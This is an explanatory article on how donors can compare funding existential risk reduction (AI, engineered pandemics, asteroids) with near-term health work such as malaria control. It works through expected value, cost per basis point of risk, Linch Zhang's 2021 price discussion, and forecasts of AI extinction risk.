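# Existential risk reduction and near-term global problems: how to compare them and divide resources between them

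## The choice between preventing extinction and helping people now

Existential risk reduction is work that lowers the probability of human extinction, or of a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The money and trained staff it uses could instead go toward fighting malaria, poverty, hunger and other harms that people suffer today. Philosophers have argued since the 1980s about how to weigh the two. The question has more recently become practical, because some large funders now pay for both and have to decide how much each should get.

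A donor with $100 million who chooses to fight malaria can buy mosquito nets, vaccines, or preventive drugs for children in the months when the disease spreads. According to World Health Organization figures in TRT World's *New tools against malaria save 1M lives but threats persist, WHO says*, newer tools of this sort helped avert about a million deaths in 2024. Malaria still killed around 610,000 people that year, most of them African children under five. The world spent $3.9 billion fighting the disease, less than half the target for 2025, so her gift would add between 2 and 3 percent.

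She could also fund work on engineered pandemics and on artificial intelligence. In 2026 Coefficient Giving, a large American philanthropic funder, asked applicants for projects that would stop anyone from creating an engineered pathogen, or improve the response if prevention fails. In AI, she could fund alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. That field already receives grants larger than her whole budget. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* mentions $160 million for a single new research organisation, Resolution.

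A donor who pays for bed nets can learn from surveys within a few years whether children slept under them and whether fewer of those children died. If she funds work to prevent an engineered pandemic and none happens, she will probably never know whether her grant helped prevent one.

### What counts as an existential catastrophe

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future. Most later writers use this definition. It covers a virus that kills everyone and a collapse after which the survivors never rebuild, though Bostrom notes that anyone who predicts such a collapse must explain why recovery would fail. Existential risk is the probability of an existential catastrophe, and an estimate of it means little without a time span. Bostrom described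 estimates of 10 to 20 percent for this century as fairly typical among people who had studied the matter, but added that they relied heavily on subjective judgment. He expected most of the risk to come from new technology, because humanity has survived asteroids and supervolcanoes for hundreds of thousands of years but has no such record with engineered organisms or machine intelligence.

A global catastrophe kills a large part of humanity but may leave survivors who recover. A nuclear war that killed a quarter of the world's people would qualify. Near-term global problems, such as malaria, are mass harms that are happening now, or that people expect within decades, and that are bad according to almost every moral view.

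A severe pandemic can be a near-term problem or an existential risk. A natural outbreak might kill millions, while an engineered one might kill a large share of humanity, or conceivably all of it. Some of the defences are the same, since the clinics and laboratories that catch Ebola early could also be the first to detect an engineered pathogen. Yet these defences are thin in poor countries. OECD's *Latest 2026 ODA projections reveal aid for health is further at risk* (2026) reports that low-income countries spend less than a thirtieth as much per person on pandemic preparedness as advanced economies do, and that almost 80 percent of that money comes from outside. The Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda were both fighting Ebola when the OECD projected that their health aid would fall by 46.6 and 53.5 percent. A donor who paid for disease surveillance there would help people now and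 also provide some protection against a global catastrophe. The amount of protection is uncertain, because a pathogen designed to evade detection might get past a system built for natural outbreaks.

### Expected value and the units of comparison

Most analysts use expected value to compare a fairly sure benefit with an unlikely but enormous one. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pandemic that would kill 80 million people has a 2 percent chance of happening in the next ten years. The expected toll is 0.02 × 80 million, or 1.6 million deaths. If the donor's $100 million lowers the chance to 1.99 percent, the expected toll falls by 0.0001 × 80 million, or 8,000 deaths.

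The drop from 2 to 1.99 percent is one basis point, or 0.01 percentage points. Writers on existential risk usually measure progress in basis points and discuss the cost per basis point, which in this example is $100 million.

Health programmes use a different unit, the healthy life-year, which is one year of life in full health. It lets a funder compare preventing a death with preventing a case of anaemia. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) set the funder's bar for health grants at one healthy life-year per $100. At that price, the donor's $100 million buys a million healthy life-years. If each pandemic death loses 40 healthy years, the pandemic grant saves 320,000 in expectation, about a third of what the malaria grant saves. If the imagined pandemic were ten times deadlier and nothing else changed, the pandemic grant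 would save 3.2 million, about three times as many as the malaria grant. Nobody can look up the right death toll or the right change in probability, so much of the disagreement between the two camps is about inputs like these.

Average returns can also mislead a donor. A programme's average return is all the good it has done divided by all the money it has spent. Its marginal return is the good the next dollar will do, which is usually lower because sensible funders take the best opportunities first. For example, as Coefficient Giving prepared to spend much more in 2026, it halved the return it required, which by its own conversion means paying up to $100 for a healthy life-year instead of $50. If a programme spent its first $100 million at $50 per healthy life-year and its second $100 million at $100, it would have bought 3 million healthy life-years at an average of about $67 each, but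 a new donor would pay $100 or more for each additional one.

Risk reduction plausibly has diminishing returns too. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, the economists Alexandrie and Eden (2023) assume that each extra unit of spending on a given disaster lowers its probability by less than the unit before. On that assumption, the first $10 million spent in a field can be highly cost-effective even if the tenth billion is not.

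### Where the question came from

The pandemic calculations above count only the people who would die. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit asked whether counting deaths is enough. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed most people see the greater difference between peace and the 99 percent war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater.

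If only the victims count, the majority is right that the difference between peace and the first war is the greater one. With 8 billion people alive, the first war would kill 7.92 billion, and the second would kill 80 million more than the first. Parfit was also counting the loss of nearly all the history that might have followed if humanity had survived. The Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old.

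The comparison therefore depends on whose lives are counted. Alexandrie and Eden point out that the first step is larger if only the present generation counts, and that Parfit's answer follows if all generations count equally. They also note that his answer assumes the survivors of the 99 percent war would have a good chance of rebuilding. If they stayed few and poor permanently, that war would also destroy most of the future, and the gap between the two wars would shrink. So someone can reject Parfit's conclusion on moral grounds, by denying that people who may never exist have a claim on us, or on factual grounds, by doubting that the survivors would recover.

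Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, quantified the future that Parfit had in mind by estimating, in a 2003 paper, how much life the accessible universe could support. In his 2013 paper, he drew the practical conclusion that impartial altruists should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, a rule of thumb he called maxipok. Toby Ord brought the case to a wider public in his book *The Precipice* (2020).

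Funding for reducing existential risk came later than the arguments for it. In an early overview of the field, Open Philanthropy found that the largest groups working broadly on global catastrophic risks, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, each had about $1.1 million a year. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has worked on both catastrophic risks and near-term problems. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) recounts that the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna launched it in 2011, and that it has since given away $7 billion. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, joined to research global public health and was at first a little sceptical of the interest in AI. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in the AI company OpenAI, likewise has one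 programme for curing diseases and another for what it calls AI resilience.

### The size of the problems and of the budgets

WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026) estimates that 4.9 million children died before their fifth birthday in 2024, about 13,400 a day. Cheap, proven measures could have prevented most of those deaths. The yearly toll has fallen by more than half since 2000, but the decline has slowed by more than 60 percent since 2015. An opinion article, Fair Observer's *Rebalancing Power in Global Health* (2026), says that child deaths rose in 2025 for the first time this century. The UN estimates behind the WHO figure stop at 2024, so that claim still needs confirmation.

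Gains in living standards have also slowed. International Health Policies' *IHP news 909* (2026) relays that the Human Development Index, which combines income, health and education, rose by 0.001 points in 2025, a fifth of its average yearly gain between 1999 and 2019. The index tracks average conditions, so it measures extreme poverty only indirectly.

Think Global Health's *The State of Global Health Funding* (2025) cites an estimate from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation that total health aid fell by 21 percent between 2024 and 2025, mostly because the United States cut its contribution by 67 percent, or more than $9 billion. That left around $39 billion, according to Fair Observer, compared with $80 billion at the pandemic peak in 2021. The OECD expects a narrower category, the health aid that rich governments give directly to other countries, to fall by 29 to 46 percent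 between 2024 and 2026, from $17.6 billion. It expects the part that goes to malaria control to fall by 60 percent.

*Impact of two decades of humanitarian and development assistance* (2026), published in *The Lancet Global Health*, projects that cuts to development aid of all kinds, including health aid, would cause 9.4 million additional deaths by 2030 if present trends continue, and 22.6 million under severe defunding. Both projections have wide margins and depend on how much of the lost money poor countries replace. The range for the milder one is 6.2 to 12.6 million, and even the low end exceeds the number of children who die worldwide in a year.

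Spending on existential risk is much smaller but is growing quickly. The amounts in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a list of the main donors to AI safety, add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion expected for 2026, with more than half of each coming from Coefficient Giving. These totals are rough because some grants appear twice, when one funder passes money through another, and the 2026 figures are largely plans. Coefficient Giving alone increased its biosecurity spending from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in the first part of 2026. Nuclear security gets far less. An older estimate in *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* put all philanthropy for it at perhaps $30 million.

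Those sums total roughly $665 million for 2025, so health aid was still about sixty times larger that year. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because health aid is mostly government money, while the existential risk figure leaves out what governments and AI companies themselves spend on safety. Some of the AI money also goes to issues that have little to do with extinction, such as the technology's effect on young people. A small budget is at most a hint that good opportunities remain, since it can also mean that few people know how to spend more money well.

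### What the donor has to decide

Before she can divide her $100 million, the donor has to decide how many healthy life-years she would give up to reduce existential risk over, for example, the next century by one basis point. She then needs to estimate what one more healthy life-year and one more basis point of risk reduction would each cost, and the cost of the basis point will be far less certain than the price of a mosquito net. She has to decide whether people who are not yet born count, and how much, because Parfit's comparison depends on it. She also has to ask whether saving lives today changes the far future. If she finds several moral views plausible and they support opposite choices, she needs a way to act without first proving one of them right. Finally, she must decide how much to give each cause, because the better use of her first million may no longer be the better use of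 her hundredth.

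## What an exchange rate between the two would state

An exchange rate between existential risk reduction and near-term good can mean what a basis point of risk reduction is worth, what it costs, or what a funder has decided to pay for it. Writers often use one of these figures where they need another. A basis point can be worth far more than it costs, and a funder can announce a price at which nobody can provide any risk reduction.

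### The value rate and the cost rate

The value rate is the number of healthy life-years someone would give up for one basis point of existential risk reduction:

value rate = value of one more basis point ÷ value of one more healthy life-year

The cost rate is the number of healthy life-years that the money for one basis point would buy:

cost rate = cost of the next basis point ÷ cost of the next healthy life-year

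Suppose the next basis point costs $100 million and a healthy life-year costs $100, which was Coefficient Giving's bar for health grants in 2026. The cost rate is then 1 million healthy life-years per basis point. Suppose also that the donor with $100 million would give up 3 million healthy life-years for a basis point. If she moves $1 million from health to risk reduction, she loses 10,000 healthy life-years and gains a hundredth of a basis point, which she values at 30,000 healthy life-years. If her value rate were 500,000, she would do better to move money from risk reduction to health.

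Moving money also changes the cost rate. As she spends more on risk reduction, the cheap opportunities run out and the next basis point costs more. As she spends less on health, she drops her weakest grants first, so the next healthy life-year gets cheaper. Both effects push the cost rate up, and she should stop when it reaches 3 million. If she funds both causes, her budget is well divided only when the two rates are equal, because otherwise she could do more good by moving another dollar. If her money runs out before the rates meet, she should give all of it to the cause where a dollar still does more good.

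The two rates depend on different kinds of evidence. A trial showing that a new vaccine saves more children than expected changes the cost rate. An argument that people who may never be born have no claim on us changes the value rate but not the cost rate.

### Lexical priority and rankings

Some donors would not accept any finite value rate. A donor who gives existential risk reduction lexical priority would choose to lower the risk by a millionth of a basis point over gaining a billion healthy life-years. She would consider health only when choosing between options that leave existential risk exactly the same, and there may be no such options, since almost any large use of money slightly affects humanity's chances. A donor with the opposite lexical priority, who thinks no reduction in a future risk could justify letting a child die today, would fund health until no preventable deaths remained.

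A very high finite exchange rate can produce the same behaviour as lexical priority. A donor who would give up a trillion healthy life-years for a basis point of risk reduction would also put her whole $100 million into risk reduction. She differs from the lexical donor only at extreme prices. If a healthy life-year costs $100, she stops paying for risk reduction when a basis point costs more than $100 trillion, while the lexical donor never stops. So a donor can give everything to one cause without thinking the other is worth nothing in comparison. Bostrom's maxipok would amount to lexical priority if applied without exception, but he offered it as a rule of thumb. Others deny that the two goods share a common scale, in which case there is no exchange rate to state.

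A ranking gives the donor less information than an exchange rate. "Risk reduction ranks above health" usually means that the next dollar does more good in risk reduction. It does not specify how much more good, or for how many dollars this remains true.

If the price of a healthy life-year stays at $100, the donor who would give up 3 million healthy life-years for a basis point of risk reduction should pay up to $300 million for it. If her first dollar buys risk reduction at $60 million per basis point, it does five times as much good as a dollar spent on health. She should therefore fund risk reduction first, but the right share of her budget depends on how fast its price rises as she spends. The figures below are invented.

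| Rise in the price of a basis point per $1 million spent | Spending at which the price reaches $300 million | Share of her $100 million for risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $120 million | 100% |
| $4 million | $60 million | 60% |
| $24 million | $10 million | 10% |

In the bottom row, she would do better to give her top-ranked cause nothing than everything. Spending all $100 million on it would reduce existential risk by about 0.15 basis points, which she values at roughly 460,000 healthy life-years, while spending the same money on near-term problems would buy a million. Giving 10% to existential risk reduction and 90% to near-term problems would get her the equivalent of 1.1 million.

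### What a funder is willing to pay

A funder's working price, the most it will pay for a basis point, can be far below what it thinks a basis point is worth. Nuño Sempere (2026) explains why in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, using the example of headphones. He once estimated that good headphones were worth between $6,000 and $100,000 to him in productivity and mental health. He would have paid $6,000 if necessary, but excellent headphones cost less than $500, so paying that much would have been a mistake. Similarly, a funder who values a basis point at $10 billion should still refuse to buy one for $1 billion if others are available for $50 million.

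Sempere thinks confusion between the two has led people to overvalue work on existential risk. A donor choosing between bed nets and biosecurity can ask how much biosecurity work would have to lower existential risk to match the lives bed nets save. If she is choosing between two biosecurity projects, she needs to know which lowers risk more cheaply.

The exchange rate used in practice also moves when budgets and opportunities change, even if nobody's values do. For example, before 2019, Open Philanthropy set its bar for near-term grants at about the level of cash transfers to the very poor, whose return it scored as 100. It then tentatively raised the bar to about 1,000, because it estimated that the charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell could still use money at that level, and it expected to find enough other grants as good. In 2026, under its new name, it lowered its bar for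 health when it had much more to spend.

Sempere suggests a lower and an upper limit on what funders should be willing to pay to reduce existential risk. For the lower limit, he assumes that funders might have $3 billion to $15 billion for the field and that total existential risk is 7 to 30 percent over roughly the next century. Spending all of that money to eliminate the risk would be a good outcome, so funders should be willing to pay at least the average price this implies, about $5.4 million per basis point. For the upper limit, he imagines a project that employs 10 to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years and averts an otherwise certain catastrophe, which comes to about $3 billion per basis point. At a higher price, humanity probably couldn't afford to solve the whole problem. He concedes that this limit doesn't strictly apply to a small donor, but treats a higher price as a warning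 sign. The two limits differ by a factor of more than 500, and both rest on ranges that he chose by judgment.

### The 2021 price discussion

The best-known attempt to put a working price on existential risk reduction began as a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. In *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off against a 0.01%...* (2021), Linch Zhang asked how much money it would be rational to give up to reduce existential risk by one basis point, assuming the money came from a sympathetic funder with plenty of cash, such as Open Philanthropy. Zhang was then a researcher at Rethink Priorities, and Forethought's *Linch Zhang* lists him as a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce existential risk.

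Zhang counted a catastrophe as existential if it would permanently keep the value of Earth-originating intelligent life below half of what it could otherwise achieve. Extinction qualifies because it would leave that value at zero. A future of extreme suffering also qualifies, since he placed its value as far below zero as the best future's is above it.

He was comfortable paying about $100 million per basis point, as long as the estimate of a project's effect was resilient. At $300 million he leaned towards funding urgent projects, but wanted more research before funding anything that could wait. At $1 billion he was weakly against funding a project straight away, but still favoured research and seed money, partly because the movement might have more to spend later and partly because a simple, convincing project might attract governments or other billionaires. Far above $10 billion he was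 against funding, and weakly against even researching a project in depth unless it was extremely large or clear. For example, he thought a guaranteed plan to solve AI risk for $100 trillion would be worth studying, even though the movement could never pay for it.

Zhang worked backwards to these figures from a single project, which he declined to name. Opinion on whether to fund it had shifted from no to yes within a few years, with little important new information, which suggests its cost was close to the most funders would pay. He then raised the price because he suspected he was more optimistic than grantmakers about how much risk the project would remove, and because he expected more money to reach the field than current prices implied. A friend of his instead divided all the movement's funds by the remaining existential risk, then adjusted for the next dollar buying less risk reduction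 than the average one. If the movement had $50 billion, as one commenter assumed, and the risk this century is one in six, as Ord estimates, the first step gives an average of $30 million per basis point. The friend's final figures were similar to Zhang's or slightly smaller.

Several people gave similar answers. Zach Stein-Perlman first said that $50 million, well directed, could buy a basis point. He then asked himself whether he would take $100 million away from existing work in exchange for a basis point, decided he absolutely would not, and lowered his figure to $25 million. This check is useful because a person should be equally willing to trade in either direction at her true rate.

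Simon Skade asked how much more dangerous the next hundred years would be if the movement lost some of its money. He guessed, without any measurements, that the risk would rise from 10 to 10.13 percent if it lost $2 billion and to 17 percent if it lost all $50 billion. The smaller loss implies a price of about $154 million per basis point and the larger one about $71 million. The second price is lower because losing everything would also mean losing the best grants.

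Other commenters gave much higher figures because they were estimating what survival is worth. Khorton multiplied 0.01 percent of 7 billion people by the $5,000 it costs to save a life and got $3.5 billion, without counting future generations. Sempere added up the value of future years with a yearly discount and got $70 billion or $333 billion, depending on his inputs. With a discount rate of almost zero, he got $100 trillion. The movement could not have paid even Khorton's price for long, because removing a one-in-six risk at $3.5 billion per 0.01 percentage point would cost nearly $6 trillion.

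Zhang was puzzled by a figure from Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy that works out to $20 billion per basis point. Another commenter explained that it came from a deliberately conservative case, research to speed up the response to new pathogens. Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether it could spend a great deal on such research and still do more good than with near-term grants. The estimate was therefore no reason to pay $20 billion per basis point while there were cheaper ways to reduce risk.

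In September 2022, Zhang added a warning that his range of $100 million to $1 billion was off the cuff and "very not robust". He didn't think it was crazy to use the numbers when time was short, and others had reached similar ones independently. But he worried that people would base large decisions on them and then cite one another as confirmation. He saw more reasons to raise the price than to lower it, though he thought overspending on marginal projects was a worse error than underspending. He attached the same warning to *.01% Fund* (2022), which proposed a fund to give $30,000 to $10 million in seed money to projects with a plausible path to reducing existential risk by a full basis point. He had no plans to launch the fund.

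Zhang's worry was justified, because one later analysis divided his range by 800,000, which is 0.01 percent of 8 billion people, and concluded that existential risk work saves a life for $125 to $1,250. Joshua TM, who co-led biosecurity grantmaking at the philanthropic organisation Effective Giving, objected that Zhang had proposed a funding threshold and had not estimated what risk reduction costs. He pointed out that a proposal for GiveWell to recommend charities that save a life for $500 would not show that any such charity exists.

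The charity evaluator SoGive's *Thresholds 1: What does good look like for longtermism?* took the median answer from the same discussion, about $1 billion, and used it to propose a tentative threshold of £750 million per basis point. But the answers included both Stein-Perlman's $25 million and Sempere's trillions, so the median mixes what funders would pay with what survival is worth. SoGive noticed that most of the answers fell below £4 billion, its own figure for the value of a basis point to people alive today, and guessed that the commenters had allowed for uncertainty. A simpler explanation is that many of them were estimating what funders would pay, not what a basis point is worth.

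### Using the rate on asteroids and climate change

Zhang wanted a price per basis point because it would help research organisations rule out causes quickly. Ord put the existential risk from asteroids this century at about one in a million, or a hundredth of a basis point. If the price of a basis point is X, removing all of that risk would be worth 1 percent of X. Ord's figure for climate change was about one in a thousand, or 10 basis points, so removing all of that risk would be worth 10X.

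| Price of a basis point (X) | All asteroid risk | All climate risk |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $1 million | $1 billion |
| $1 billion | $10 million | $10 billion |

If every realistic asteroid project costs far more than 1 percent of X, a funder who cares only about existential risk can stop looking at asteroids. Zhang imagined a small project that could still qualify. It would cost $100,000, remove a tenth of the asteroid risk, and need little oversight. This would reduce existential risk by a thousandth of a basis point, at a rate of $100 million per basis point, which he considered a pretty good deal. He added that projects this small rarely make sense in practice because finding and evaluating them takes expensive staff time.

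The climate figure is an upper limit because no project would remove the whole risk. A project that removed a tenth of it would be worth X. The calculation also leaves out the benefits of climate work other than avoiding extinction, such as the floods, heat and crop failures it could prevent. Zhang said that such near-term benefits might still justify the work.

### What one basis point includes

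The value of a basis point depends on which catastrophe it prevents. Zhang's definition covers extinction, which destroys all of the future's value, and would also cover a permanent dictatorship that left 40 percent of it. If the donor would give up 3 million healthy life-years to prevent a basis point of extinction risk, and values other outcomes in proportion, she should give up only 1.8 million for the same reduction in the risk of the dictatorship, and 6 million for the same reduction in the risk of Zhang's worst future, which is as bad as the best one is good. A catastrophe that left 60 percent of the future's value would not meet the definition, though it would have counted under a 90 percent cut-off that Zhang also considered.

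The price also depends on the time span. Zhang told commenters that he meant the next hundred years, to match Ord's estimates. But humanity could survive this century and be destroyed in a later one. Skade suggested correcting for this by dividing the price by the chance of avoiding later catastrophes. If that chance is 50 percent, reducing this century's risk by one basis point adds only half a basis point to humanity's chance of lasting survival, and his $154 million becomes $308 million.

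SoGive considered a more extreme case, in which humanity could last another 800,000 years and faces the same risk every century. If that risk is one in six, the chance of surviving all 8,000 centuries is practically zero. To raise that chance by one basis point, humanity would have to cut the risk to about 0.11 percent per century, a reduction of 1,656 basis points, and keep it there for the whole period.

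A reader can also mistake 0.01 percentage points (one basis point) for 0.01 percent of the existing risk. If the total risk is one in six, lowering it by 0.01 percent of itself removes only a sixth of a basis point, so paying $100 million for that reduction means paying $600 million per basis point. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* (2023) avoids the ambiguity by counting in microdooms, each a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe. A basis point equals 100 microdooms.

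Even in percentage points, the same project can score differently depending on what else threatens humanity. A commenter on *.01% Fund* imagined a project that removes an independent 1 percent risk. If there are no other risks, the project reduces total risk from 1 percent to zero, or by 100 basis points. If other risks add up to 99 percent, it reduces total risk from 99.01 to 99 percent, or by one basis point. The commenter preferred to measure the proportional change in the chance of survival, which rises by about 1 percent in both cases. People who disagree about AI risk could then agree on a score for an asteroid project. But to turn that score into value, each of them would have to multiply it by their own estimate of the chance of survival, so they would still disagree about the project's value.

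Another commenter proposed dropping the general definition and asking how much a funder should pay to prevent immediate extinction. In the example, an enormous asteroid has a 0.01 percent chance of hitting Earth and would kill everyone if it did, and only the funder will notice it in time to redirect it. This version needs no 50 percent threshold or hundred-year limit, and a funder could ask separately how bad a dictatorship or a collapse would be compared with extinction. It changes the unit slightly, because humanity might escape the asteroid and still fall to something else. If the other risks come to one in six, redirecting the asteroid lowers total risk by five-sixths of a basis point, so a price of $100 million per basis point becomes about $83 million for the asteroid. If they come to 99 percent, the price becomes $1 million.

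## Estimating what it costs to reduce existential risk

No one can buy a basis point of risk reduction directly, so a donor has to work out its price from quantities she can at least guess at. The usual method multiplies three of them:

risk removed by a grant = baseline risk × share of it that work could remove × share of that work the grant pays for

The baseline risk is the probability of a catastrophe if the funder gives nothing. The cost per basis point is the size of the grant divided by the number of basis points of risk it removes.

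Suppose the donor with $100 million is considering AI safety research, and she estimates the existential risk from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, or 300 basis points. She guesses that an extra $10 billion of research would reduce that risk by a tenth, or 30 basis points. Her grant would pay for 1 percent of that research, so it would reduce the risk by 0.3 basis points, at a cost of $333 million per basis point. That is just above her earlier limit of $300 million, so she should turn the research down.

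An error in any factor makes the price wrong by the same multiple. If the research could remove only a hundredth of the risk, a basis point would cost $3.3 billion. Multiplying by her 1 percent share also ignores diminishing returns. If the most promising projects already have money, her grant will remove less than 0.3 basis points. If there is an even chance that another funder would have paid for the same projects, her expected contribution halves and the price rises to $667 million.

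### The baseline risk

In 2020, Ord estimated a one in six chance of existential catastrophe over the next century, including about 10 percentage points from AI. The current version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) compares these figures with a newer forecast from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. In March 2026, the combined forecast was a 5 percent chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, including about 3 percentage points from AI.

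AI researchers give higher answers on average, but how much higher depends on whether one uses the median or the mean. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 of them estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The question had no deadline. If the donor used these answers anyway and kept her other guesses, her price would be $200 million per basis point with the median and about $62 million with the mean.

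Survey results also depend on who answers. People who had chosen to attend a public event at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5 percent to nearly the same question before the event began. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that the AI experts who knew least about safety research were also the least worried. Perhaps studying the arguments persuades people, or perhaps people who are already worried are more likely to study them. A survey taken at one moment can't show which explanation is right.

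The clearest comparison between domain experts and trained forecasters comes from a tournament held from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes how the tournament brought experts together with superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Hadshar, writing with the institute, counts 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, the median expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent, and months of structured debate barely narrowed the gap.

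Here is what the donor's $100 million would buy under these baselines if her other guesses stayed the same. The comparison is rough because the sources define the catastrophe slightly differently.

| Source of the baseline | Risk from AI | Risk removed by the grant | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | 0.038 basis points | $2.6 billion |
| Experts, 2022, and Metaculus, 2026 | 3% | 0.3 basis points | $333 million |
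| Ord, 2020 | 10% | 1 basis point | $100 million |

A donor who can't tell whether the experts or the superforecasters are right should average their probabilities. With equal weights, the average is 1.69 percent and the price is about $590 million. That is less than twice the price based on the experts' probability alone, even though their probability is about eight times the superforecasters'.

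The track records of the superforecasters and the experts so far don't settle which group deserves more weight. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored both groups on 38 short-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that they did about equally well overall. Superforecasters did worse on AI progress. Longterm Wiki reports that they gave an average probability of 9.7 percent to advances that then happened, while the experts gave 24.6 percent. This is a reason to trust the superforecasters less on how fast AI will improve, but someone can foresee fast progress and still misjudge whether it will kill everyone.

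The institute surveyed a newer panel in May and June 2026 and reported the results in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Assuming slow AI progress to 2030, the median expert estimated a 2 percent chance that by 2100 AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. Assuming rapid progress, the median estimate was 10 percent for catastrophes caused by AI and 15 percent for those from all causes. If one in ten of the AI catastrophes ended in extinction or permanent collapse, the existential risk from AI in the rapid case would be 1 percent, and the donor's price would be $1 billion per basis point.

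For smaller disasters, the order reversed, and superforecasters gave the higher estimate. The median superforecaster gave a 70 percent chance, and the median expert 62 percent, that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. So superforecasters seem to expect AI to do serious harm but to doubt that the harm would grow into extinction.

### Published estimates for asteroids, pathogens and AI

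The cost of reducing existential risk is easiest to estimate for asteroids, because astronomers can count them and geologists can date past impacts. Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, considered a hypothetical plan to find every near-Earth asteroid over a century and deflect any that would hit Earth. He assumed that humanity would otherwise last 1.6 million years with a population of 10 billion, so extinction would mean losing 16 quadrillion life-years. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, cite his result as a cost of about $2.50 per life-year.

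At $2.50 per life-year, reducing existential risk by one basis point costs $4 trillion ($2.50 × 16 quadrillion life-years × 0.0001). The plan's cost per life-year is low because Matheny assumed such a long future. If humanity had only another thousand years, the same plan would cost $4,000 per life-year.

Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, updated the calculation for the search that astronomers have actually carried out. It has cost about $600 million and has found more than 95 percent of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide. His formula is:

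cost per life saved = cost ÷ (probability of impact × lives lost × chance that early detection averts the loss)

For asteroids at least 10 kilometres wide, he assumed a 1-in-1.5-million chance of impact per century, a 1 percent chance that an impact would kill everyone, and a future of 100 trillion lives on Earth. He also assumed that early detection would give humanity a 1-in-20 chance of averting the loss, and estimated a cost of $18,000 per life saved. At that rate, reducing extinction risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points) would cost $180 trillion.

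Newberry acknowledges that the 1 in 20 is a placeholder, since nobody has ever stopped an impact. For the asteroids still untracked, he instead assumed that further work could remove nearly all the risk, which gave a cost of just under $1,800 per life. Using 1 in 20 would have given about $36,000. He also estimated a cost of about $31,600 per life for asteroids between 1 and 10 kilometres wide, which might kill a quarter of humanity without causing extinction. That estimate doesn't depend on how long humanity's future is.

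Millett and Snyder-Beattie made the same kind of estimate for engineered pathogens, for which there is no equivalent of the asteroid count. They started with a World Bank estimate of the cost of bringing the world's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards, and extended it to $250 billion over a century. The World Bank expected such a programme to prevent at least 20 percent of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed a reduction of only 1 percent for extinction-level pathogens, because an attacker would probably design the pathogen to defeat medical defences.

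They estimated the baseline risk in three ways. First, they used an informal survey of participants at a 2008 Oxford conference, whose median estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 were 0.05 percent from a natural pandemic and 2 percent from an engineered one. Second, they put the chance that research on dangerous pathogens would start a global pandemic, by accident or misuse, at 0.016 to 0.8 percent a year. They assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would end humanity, a figure they call somewhat arbitrary. Third, they took the pattern in past attacks and wars, in which deadlier events are rarer by a regular ratio, and extended it to events that kill more than 5 billion people. They assumed that a tenth of those events would lead to extinction.

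| Source of the baseline | Extinction risk over a century | Cost per life-year | Implied cost per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 survey | 0.05% to 2% | $0.125 to $5 | $125 billion to $5 trillion |
| Pathogen research | 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 | $31 trillion to $1,600 trillion |
| Past attacks and wars | 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $18 trillion to $50 trillion |

The costs per life-year assume that extinction would destroy 10 quadrillion life-years. If future benefits are discounted by 5 percent a year, the cost per life-year is $1,300 to $52,000 with the survey baseline and $330,000 or more with the pathogen-research baseline. Millett and Snyder-Beattie concluded that, at this discount rate, ordinary health care would be better value under the two lower baseline estimates of risk.

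Even the cheapest basis point in the table costs over a hundred times the prices Zhang proposed in 2021. But the $250 billion would also improve health care for everyone, so not all of it should count as the cost of reducing extinction risk. Cheaper, more targeted measures may exist. Millett and Snyder-Beattie note that in 2017 the support unit for the treaty banning biological weapons had three staff and cost under $1 million a year, while the body that enforces the chemical weapons ban had a budget of $77 million. A biological weapons body with the same budget as the chemical weapons body would cost $7.7 billion over a century. If the baseline risk is 2 percent, it would have to remove about 4 percent of that risk to reach $1 billion per basis point, and nobody knows whether it could.

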